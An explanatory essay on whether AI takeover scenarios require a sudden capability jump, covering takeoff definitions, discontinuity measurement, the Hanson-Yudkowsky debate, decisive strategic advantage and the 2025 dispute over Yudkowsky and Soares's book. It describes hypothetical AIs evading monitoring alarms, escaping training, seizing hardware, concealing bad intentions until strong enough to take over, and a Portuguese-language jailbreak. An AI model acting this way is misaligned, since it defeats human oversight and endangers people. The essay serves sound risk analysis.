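# Do AI takeover scenarios depend on a sudden, unprecedented jump in capability?

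## What do "takeover", "sudden jump" and "unprecedented" mean here?

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes, by force, by deception or by slowly accumulating influence. The systems in such scenarios are usually misaligned, meaning they act on goals their makers and users did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the danger as AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper distinguishes this from a human takeover, in which the people who control a very capable AI use it to seize power.

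Official documents mostly use a broader term, loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to any situation in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether people ceded control passively or AI systems actively undermined it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on the active kind, which requires that AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, be inclined to use them, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. None of these conditions specifies how fast capabilities must advance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, so loss of control does not always involve a takeover. For example, a police force that relies on a biased facial recognition system has less control over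 whom it arrests, even though the software has not gained any.

Most takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers define its start and end differently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on limiting AI development by agreement, defines takeoff as starting with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ending with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The paper puts this period at 18 months for a laboratory working at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

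### Three claims in one objection

Many people who doubt takeover scenarios do so because AI seems to improve gradually. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, records the argument that current progress is narrow and gradual, that nothing points toward sudden human-level AI, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore neither imminent nor credible. Another argument in the study adds that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. The first argument depends on the unstated premise that a catastrophe would require sudden progress.

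The objection involves three separate claims about AI. The suddenness claim is that AI capability will abruptly rise far above its earlier trend. The superiority claim is that AI will become far more capable than people. The novelty claim is that nothing like this has happened before. These claims often appear together, but none implies another.

An AI can surpass humans without a sudden jump, as chess programs did. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running collection of case studies in the history of technology by the research group AI Impacts, found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Over those years, programs went from losing to grandmasters to beating every human player. An AI could also improve suddenly without surpassing humans. If it went from the level of a schoolchild to that of an ordinary office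 worker in one week and then stopped improving, it would still be no better than millions of people.

Novelty is also independent of speed and of the size of the capability gap. Other technologies, such as nuclear explosives, have made abrupt jumps, so a sudden jump in AI would not be new merely because it was sudden. A large gap in capability would not be new in every sense either, since humans already far outstrip all other animals. Conversely, an AI that took fifty years to match competent professionals and never got any better would still be the first non-human thing able to do their work, and anyone with enough hardware could copy it. A development can therefore be "unprecedented" in one respect and not in another, so asserting or denying that it is unprecedented is not very informative without specifying the respect.

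None of the three claims is a prediction of takeover either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the problem of controlling AI can arise without an abrupt jump in capability, and that even a substantial acceleration would not by itself establish a path to catastrophe.

### Measuring a jump in years

"Sudden" is vague enough that two people can look at the same graph and disagree about it. AI Impacts made it measurable by asking how many years early an advance arrived, compared with what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. An advance of this kind is a discontinuity. The calculation, as set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, comes to this:

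jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − (years since last value)

In an invented example, an index of AI ability has gained 10 points a year for a long time, and then a new model scores 50 points above the previous day's best. Fifty points is five years of progress at the old rate, and almost no time has passed, so the index has jumped five years. If the same gain had taken a full year, the jump would be four years, because one year of progress was expected anyway. The group's own example is larger, with a measure that has been rising two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

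AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large, so the hypothetical five-year leap would be too small to count. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, it also records no discontinuity when a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the overdue progress at once. The researchers also judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful, and they call a jump "robust" only if it was.

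A second invented index starts at 10 points and gains 10 in the first year, 20 in the next, then 40, with the yearly gain doubling every year. In the tenth year it gains 5,120 points, more than the first index would gain in 500 years. Yet this is not a jump, because the index has doubled every year from the beginning, and doubling again in the tenth year is exactly one year's worth of progress.

This verdict depends on comparing the tenth year with the right curve. A straight line fitted to the first nine years would give an average gain of about 568 points a year and make the tenth year look like a jump of eight years. AI Impacts treats most trends as linear or exponential and leans toward exponential in doubtful cases, but the choice of curve can greatly change the result. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects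 ship size to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Whether an AI system "broke the trend" likewise depends on which trend the speaker had in mind and how well it fits.

### Fast without being sudden

The doubling index is also the simplest picture of why speed and smoothness are different properties. An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, would have this shape. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, although people living through it might see little difference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across the board.)

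To show what very fast progress would be like even without a single leap, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technologies would still arrive in their original order, each building on the one before, but people would have a tenth of the time to think about them.

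The field's vocabulary obscures this distinction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" and "fast" differently, to contrast a continuous acceleration spread across many groups with a breakthrough within a small group. Under his economic test for telling them apart, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

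"Slow" here describes the order of events, which would themselves be very quick. At 3% growth a year, roughly the recent pace, the world economy takes a little over 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four requires 19%, and doubling in one requires 100%. A world that passed Christiano's test might go from 19% growth to 100% within a few years. On Bostrom's timescale, that would be a moderate takeoff.

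Daniel Kokotajlo, working for AI Impacts, checked estimates of world output since 10,000 BC for any doubling that had not followed an earlier one taking at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3,000 BC, and the records for the older one are thin. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years. A slow takeoff would be gradual, in that it would keep the pattern, but it would also be unprecedented, because the world economy has never grown that fast.

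The forum writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that newcomers take "slow" to mean "a long way off". Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", which are better terms. In a smooth takeoff, early AI helps to build later AI from the start, so the whole process may well finish sooner than one that depends on a late breakthrough.

### Skill, power and lead

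Another weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures the economy rather than AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, the AI part begins at 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, and it had not doubled over any four-year period before that. The economic test therefore counts this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout and was simply too small to noticeably affect the total until near the end.

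Real-world power can therefore jump while measured skill improves steadily, because some tasks become possible only once skill passes a threshold. A burglar who learns to open one more kind of lock each month is improving steadily, but can't open a safe with ten different locks until the tenth month.

A leap in capability can also change less than one would expect. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The first bombs gave their owner a terrible new ability, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy released per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. For AI, there may be a long delay between being able to do a job and doing it across the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation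 RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour 2116. Both dates look late after the progress of the last two years. The 69-year gap still suggests that respondents thought about the two milestones very differently, although the wording of such questions alone can move answers by ten or fifteen years.

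People also use "jump" to mean that a single project pulls far ahead of its rivals. A large enough lead would give that project what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate everyone else. If every laboratory made the same leap in the same week, the index would jump but no laboratory would gain on the others. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, defines a discontinuity in this competitive sense, as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, and lists what different authors expect. Three of its rows show that a scenario can have some of these features without the others. The first is the scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on AI risk.

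| Scenario | World changes greatly before the critical level of AI | Intelligence explosion | One project suddenly far ahead | One project can come to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The row for Kokotajlo shows domination without a jump, though it is a simplification, since the page notes that he has several scenarios in mind. The doubling index shows how this could happen. If one project is a year behind another, the follower has 10 points when the leader has 20, and nine years later they have 5,120 and 10,240. The lead is still one year and the ratio is still two to one, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 5,120. The larger gap makes no difference if the ratio is what counts in a conflict, but if some decisive ability requires 10,000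 points, the leader has it alone for a year.

AI Impacts held that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), which introduced the group's arguments, Katja Grace thought that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely.

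## Why did the original takeover scenario include a sudden jump?

The idea that machines might far surpass people is older than the idea that they would do so within a week. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes this proviso, which shorter quotations leave out.

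The passage describes a feedback loop and a machine far above human level, but it gives no timetable and mentions no secret project or seizure of power. Good was also hopeful about the machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

The best-known takeover scenario with a sudden jump comes from Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far smarter than anything else. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours.

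In Yudkowsky's story, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build an AI that is less intelligent than they are but works much faster and can rewrite its own code. At first the rewriting achieves little. Past some threshold, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and the AI reaches the level of a very smart human, learns to do AI research and quickly surpasses its makers. It then acquires physical power, for instance by ordering custom proteins over the internet and using them to build molecular machines. Finally, it remakes the world to suit its goals, which are wrong because its makers never specified them well enough and the haphazard rewriting may have changed them further.

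Yudkowsky offered several reasons to expect the jump, any one of which might be enough. One was that an AI could suddenly gain much more hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors might calculate that its planned improvements will take fifty years, then break into badly defended computers across the internet and finish much sooner. Another was that an AI would speed up abruptly once it understood AI theory as well as its designers. Yudkowsky also thought that a self-improving system would either stall or explode, except in a narrow range of conditions that would produce gradual improvement.

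### What the jump does in the story

The jump was therefore a forecast about AI development, which Yudkowsky defended on its own merits. But it also makes the takeover much easier to explain, most obviously by giving one project an unmatched lead. Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to this point, and Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to that chapter, summarises the reasoning. Whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far it leads the others. In past technology races, the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. If a takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes about twelve weeks before the runner-up begins.

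For this to work, the leader's gains must also stay with the leader. Yudkowsky expected them to, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that an improvement to one system would be of little use to another.

A jump also leaves people no time to notice a problem and fix it. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's fear as an AI that goes from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, without ever being both visible and weak enough to destroy. Yudkowsky compared the jump to a sphere of plutonium just past its critical point, whose neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, points out that the possibility of such a jump makes it much more important to get an AI's values right on the first try. The same demand came up again in the 2025 dispute over a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

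Finally, the jump leaves no rival AI able to resist. Even if people can't stop a superintelligence, another superintelligence might. If several AIs are about equally strong, they can restrain each other, or people can use the ones they trust against the ones they don't. But if one system jumps ahead, all the others are still near or below human level when it acts. Bostrom called a world with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton", and thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it to create a singleton than a human group with the same advantage.

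Whether the AI could build molecular machines or outwit governments depends on how capable it eventually becomes, not on whether it gets there in a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky did not think the scenario required a week-long takeoff. Near the end of the debate, he wrote that a two-year foom would still support the argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. In this version, nobody intervenes because the project is secret rather than because the takeoff is fast.

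Yudkowsky also described a scenario in which several AIs might advance at a similar pace, trade improvements, reach a compromise among themselves and discard humanity together. Hanson doubted this. He argued that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. This disagreement is about whether AIs would cooperate against people, and it has little to do with how fast any of them improved.

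### Could one project outgrow the world?

In 2008 Hanson thought it worth watching for a transition to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster, which would take several years and happen at some point in the next century. The disagreement was over whether one project could keep that growth to itself.

To test the idea, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson thought the team fell short because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which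 usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought it fell short because using computers to build better computers did not compound fast enough to take off, and would not have done so even if the team had made its own chips and electricity. He expected improvements to compound far more strongly in an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking.

A project that starts small would need to grow enormously to take over. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. In a note in Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a team with $100 billion would need a factor of only 100, so the objection weakens as AI projects grow. A commenter on the guide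 added that a project could dominate the world without out-producing it, by targeting the major armies or stealing what others make. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm would be to take theirs. That is plausible while the firm has visible wealth but no military power, and less plausible once it has military power too.

### What a lead is worth

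A project can gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump. At today's pace, a project that is six months ahead of its rival has made six months more progress. If progress runs ten times faster and the rival is still six calendar months behind, the lead equals five years of progress at today's pace. The table converts several leads into the equivalent amount of progress at today's pace.

| Lead on the calendar | Today's pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
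|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

Yudkowsky had used a more extreme version in 2008, in which simulated human researchers think 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a 50-minute lead gives them about a year of thought, and a one-day lead gives them 27 years.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied this arithmetic to a world without a sudden jump, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that, at several points since industrialisation began, a 30-year technological lead would have let one country conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that Germany as it was in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910.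 That comparison is a little generous, because Germany would soon have run short of fuel and parts that nobody in 1910 could supply. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the 30-year lead becomes a lead of three years to about four months. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over such a world.

Real wars give some support to the first step. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead routed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. A six-month lead would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace only if progress ran 40 to 60 times faster. At ten times today's pace, it would equal only five years, which may well not be decisive. Kokotajlo's post equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but at 10 to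 100 times today's pace it would equal 5 to 50 years.

Kokotajlo found a larger mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). The argument assumed that a six-month lead would stay six months long while everything sped up, but whether it would depends on what causes the speedup.

Suppose the leader is half a year's work ahead when research becomes ten times faster. If the speed-up comes from tools that both projects can use, the follower can do that half-year's work in 18 days, so the lead shrinks to 18 days. If each project gets its speed only from its own AI, the follower reaches every stage six months after the leader. By the time the follower's research accelerates, the leader has been working at ten times the speed for six months and is ahead by five years' work at the original speed. Kokotajlo compares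 this second case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows even though they stay three seconds apart. The first case is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally.

Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, but that two of its steps were right. A 30-year lead was enough for a decisive advantage during much of the industrial era, and leads of a few months to a few years are common. A smooth takeoff can still give one project a decisive advantage, but only if that project produces a large part of the progress. Kokotajlo guessed that producing 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but not that a company could.

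Theft could also close the gap. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project did not prevent a four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons, but building those weapons takes reactors and uranium as well as blueprints. A trained AI is a file that spies could copy. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs assume the Chinese government has probably penetrated the labs already. However, a leader may not need to hide everything. Another RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which a country or company extends its lead by deploying its AI widely and reinvesting the gains. Selling the technology gives rivals access to it but also funds the next round of development.

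### Hanson's stack of assumptions

In 2023, Hanson put the probability of the foom scenario at much less than one percent. The scenario requires an advance that comes in one unusually large step instead of many small ones. That advance must improve an AI's performance at a very wide range of tasks, and one project must keep a powerful technology secret for a long time. Hanson considered each of these rare in the history of technology, and all three together rarer still. The AI must also become an agent that pursues its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice, even though they would constantly test and monitor such a valuable product.

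Multiplying small probabilities in this way is correct only if the assumptions are independent. Suppose four assumptions each have a one-in-five chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.16%. If the first makes each of the others 70% likely, the chance is nearly 7%, more than forty times higher.

There are good reasons to expect some dependence between the parts of the scenario. If an AI discovered how to improve its own general reasoning, that one discovery would make it advance abruptly and on many tasks at once. Repeatedly rewriting itself might also change its goals, as Yudkowsky expected. And a fast takeoff makes secrecy easy, because a project whose AI takes off in a week only has to keep the secret for a week. But if the initial burst of self-improvement has one chance in a thousand, the whole scenario has at most that chance, however closely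 the rest follows from it.

Much therefore depends on how likely the burst is, and the two sides disagree about whether history is a guide to that. Hanson based his estimate on how often past technologies behaved this way. But none of those technologies could do research, and human brains stayed much the same while people invented them. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that trends from that period would not hold once AI was improving itself. Hanson distrusted such reasoning because new theories about the distant future are easy to invent and hard to check. He wanted theories to succeed on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used that rule to foresee the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so.

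That concession seems right to me​​‌, and it weakens the estimate of well under one percent without putting a high figure in its place.

 A process that has never run has no track record, good or bad.

A smooth takeoff still requires AI to become capable at a very wide range of tasks, but many ordinary improvements can add up to that. It doesn't require one large, sudden advance or a single discovery that works on every task.

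Without a sudden jump, a single project would have to keep its methods secret for months or years instead of a week to dominate, while also doing much of the world's relevant research. If many AIs act together, no project needs a technological secret, but the AIs must hide their intentions from everyone who works with them.

The AI's goals do not have to change radically, since goals that were wrong from the start would be just as dangerous if nobody detected them. Software testing misses some serious faults, such as Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, which went unnoticed for about two years. But a coding error that causes no visible problems is easier to miss than a pattern of behaviour in a product that its owners study every day.

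Hanson's figure is therefore not an estimate for takeover in general, because it covers a combination of events that a smooth takeoff does not require. But his doubt about inattentive owners applies more strongly when progress is smooth, because people who have years to test a series of gradually improving AIs get many more chances to catch bad goals than people who have a week.

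## Does the argument for takeover still hold if AI improves gradually?

Extra chances to catch an AI's bad goals help only if people can learn enough from them. In late 2025, there was a long public argument about whether they can, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, whatever the builders intended.

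The argument goes roughly like this. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely or check afterwards what they are. A very capable system will therefore end up with goals its makers did not want. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the system will try to gain power and to get rid of anyone who could switch it off. Alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, has to succeed on the first system able to take over, because after a failure nobody would be left to try again. None of these steps is explicitly about how quickly AI improves, but several critics thought the last one depends on it.

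### Collier's review and Harms's reply

Clara Collier made this objection at length in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thought this assumes that existing AIs are so unlike a future superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing about it. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, Collier argued, people will have more than one shot. Collier therefore thought the book needed to defend a fast takeoff, and counted two sentences on it. The complaint was originally about the intelligence explosion, but Collier later changed the wording to "fast takeoff" and added that Yudkowsky denies relying on either.

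In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) defended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against Collier's criticism. Harms, who works at MIRI, thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but went through the book's main claims and found none that depends on one. Harms also objected to treating "continuous" as meaning "slow". The scenario *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

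Harms argued that we get only one try at alignment, and used the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything space agencies have learned from launching many spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt. Harms therefore did not claim that earlier work is irrelevant. Harms agreed that a long period with weaker AIs would improve people's skill at alignment, but said they would be practicing on easier problems.

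Collier narrowed the claim in a comment under Harms's post, accepting that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong target and that gradual progress does not guarantee safety. Collier claimed only that there is a strong argument that people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and that the book does not deal with this argument adequately. Collier would have agreed with the title if it had been that there was an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, but thought the book's certainty still required a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors.

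### Did Sable wake up overnight?

Much of the disagreement concerns a story in the middle of the book. A company called Galvanic has an AI called Sable, which can spread its thinking over a huge number of chips. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English, so Galvanic's engineers rely on other AIs for a rough translation. One night they give it some hard mathematical problems and let it think for sixteen hours. Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up with something like a different language, and Galvanic's alarms, trained on the old patterns, don't go off. It gets around its training against escaping, gets out, and takes over the world within months, with the help of a virus that causes cancer. It becomes vastly more intelligent only after people have lost control.

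Collier took this to be an AI that wakes up overnight with a new ability and a new desire to escape. The book's wording, "a new sort of mind begins to think", encourages that reading. Other readers in the same discussion disagreed with Collier. One pointed out that the book describes earlier AIs having similar thoughts about avoiding retraining, and that the only new thing about Sable's plan is that it works. The same reader compared Sable's technical improvements to those between one real generation of models and the next, and thought the story was only somewhat less gradual than the most likely future.

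Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI's staff, went further and called the story a soft takeoff, because Sable stays at around human level until it has won. Bensinger said the idea for the sixteen-hour run came from o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done much better than its predecessors on a reasoning test. Advances of that size are regular in the field, and over a longer period they add up to a fairly smooth curve.

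In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, found the story implausible for a more technical reason. He noted that Sable's night of thinking is a small addition to all the training that came before it, and he did not believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a single such run.

Collier is right that the story contains a sudden break, but Bensinger is also right that it need not be a break in capability. Sable's skill may rise by an amount that would look ordinary on a chart of AI progress. Galvanic's alarms still stop working overnight, much as the burglar suddenly gets into the safe after his skills have grown slowly.

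Breaks of this kind do happen. In 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese could get around the refusal. The book uses this as evidence that safeguards fail once conditions differ from those in training. It is good evidence that they *can* fail without any leap in ability. But this failure was survivable, so companies could work on it after users noticed it. The story of Sable is frightening because the AI needs only one such failure to take over.

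### MacAskill and Bensinger

The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book on X, and *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025), a forum post about this dispute, reproduces the relevant part. MacAskill thought that large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, though AI might still go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years. The book's opening part skips from current models to strong superintelligence. MacAskill considered the period in between crucial, because people would then have a great deal of AI labour to help with alignment and a much better idea of what the first superintelligence will be like. They would first align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next, more capable one, and so on.

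Bensinger replied that trend lines in computing usually last a few years before a different line fits better, so a smooth path to superintelligence would need a lot of things to go right. He added that even if capability scores did stay on trend, nobody knows which score corresponds to which practical ability. He also argued that even the best-known supporters of a soft takeoff have been unsure of it. According to Bensinger, Christiano gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022, Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might raise this to 50%, and he then lost the bet.

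Bensinger's main claim, though, was that a soft takeoff would not help much, and would be better than a hard one only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. Bensinger also had little hope that AIs could help with alignment. In Bensinger's view, alignment needs a new understanding of how intelligence works, and an AI clever enough to supply it is probably clever enough to notice that its goals differ from ours.

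That would be a serious problem if all of an AI's abilities rose together, but Barak points out that AI skills are very uneven compared with human ones. An AI could be an excellent research assistant but a poor conspirator. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* (2025) adds that people already trust one another in some contexts and not in others, and that there are many ways to find out what a particular AI can be trusted with. Checking is easiest where a wrong answer shows up quickly, as in a proof or a program, but only some alignment research is like this.

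Bensinger had read the review as a call for governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill denied this, favouring a wide range of measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. MacAskill also expects AI-run research to speed progress up several times over, so the two agree that progress could be fast. MIRI holds that present alignment work is insufficient, which is a more modest claim than calling it irrelevant. MacAskill mainly questioned how anyone can be sure that *all* the work will be insufficient, including work by AIs of roughly human ability during extra time that people gain by restricting those AIs or making deals with them. MacAskill gave 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and has put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%.

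### One soldier a day

Bensinger illustrated the last step of the book's argument with a ruler who feels safe from a coup because the general's army grows by just one soldier a day. The slow pace doesn't make the ruler any safer, because the general will eventually command enough soldiers to win, and the ruler can learn little about what he will do then by testing him while he is too weak to win. If the ruler could read the general's mind and found him wondering whether a coup would work yet, the ruler could try to stop him thinking that way, but wouldn't know whether the change would last once a coup could succeed.

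People often use "the critical try" to mean the first time that an AI able to take over is in a position to attempt it. In a remark quoted in MacAskill's review, Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. A reply to Barak, apparently from Yudkowsky, described the gap as the one between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if AI crosses that gap gradually, what people learn from the first kind of failure must still hold once the second kind is possible.

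A simple model with invented numbers shows what a smooth approach does and doesn't change. Suppose that AI capability starts at zero and rises by exactly one point a month. The chance that an attempted coup would succeed follows an S-curve, which is almost flat at first, steep in the middle and almost flat again near certainty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(capability − 60) ÷ 5))

| Month | Capability | Chance that a coup would succeed |
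|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 40 | 2% |
| 50 | 50 | 12% |
| 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 70 | 70 | 88% |
| 80 | 80 | 98% |

Here the odds of a coup rise gradually, from 12% to 88% over about 20 months. Barak is right to doubt that there would be a distinct before and after, because there is no single month in which AI becomes "able" to take over. But the critical try is still there, spread over those 20 months, and some attempt could still be the one that succeeds. If progress were ten times faster, the same rise would take two months.

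One way to learn is from failed attempts. An AI that tried to take over in month 50 would fail about seven times out of eight, and people would then have evidence that an AI would try. This is an advantage of gradual progress, since a leap from 30 points to 80 would skip these months. But the evidence is worth very little if nobody acts on it. If a new AI tried every month from month 50 onwards and people changed nothing, the chance that at least one had succeeded would reach 61% by the fifth attempt.

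Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they suggest that AIs may not do anything unmistakably alarming while still too weak to be dangerous. They also predict that people will get used to escape attempts, so that each slightly more competent attempt causes little alarm. Harms likewise thinks that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make them change course.

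People have ignored warning signs before. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because the rubber seals in one of its boosters were too cold to close properly. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and managers had kept flying. Barak expects AI failures to grow in size before any is fatal, and accepts that people might explain them all away. But then humanity would have had many chances and missed them all, rather than only one. An attempted AI coup that did visible damage would be much harder to dismiss than odd behaviour in a laboratory.

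People can also learn from weaker systems how training shapes goals and which alignment methods keep working as systems grow. They can't directly observe how a system behaves when a takeover attempt would probably succeed. One of the replies to Barak describes this problem using two capability thresholds. Above the first, AIs with bad intentions can reliably hide them, and above the second, which is higher, they can take over. If reliable hiding begins at month 40 in the model, the last plotters that people catch have a 2% chance of success, and the methods people developed by studying them have to keep working for years without any further check. These plotters may also be a misleading sample, because they were bad at hiding.

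If AIs could hide their intentions reliably only from month 80, people would see bad intentions throughout the months before. The order of the two thresholds therefore matters more than how smoothly capability grows. Barak thinks early hiding is unlikely, because AIs would have to conceal their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and each generation would have to wait for a later one to act. The waiting does seem a lot to assume, but the concealment may be easier than it sounds, since an AI that does nothing suspicious while it is weak has little to conceal until someone tests it.

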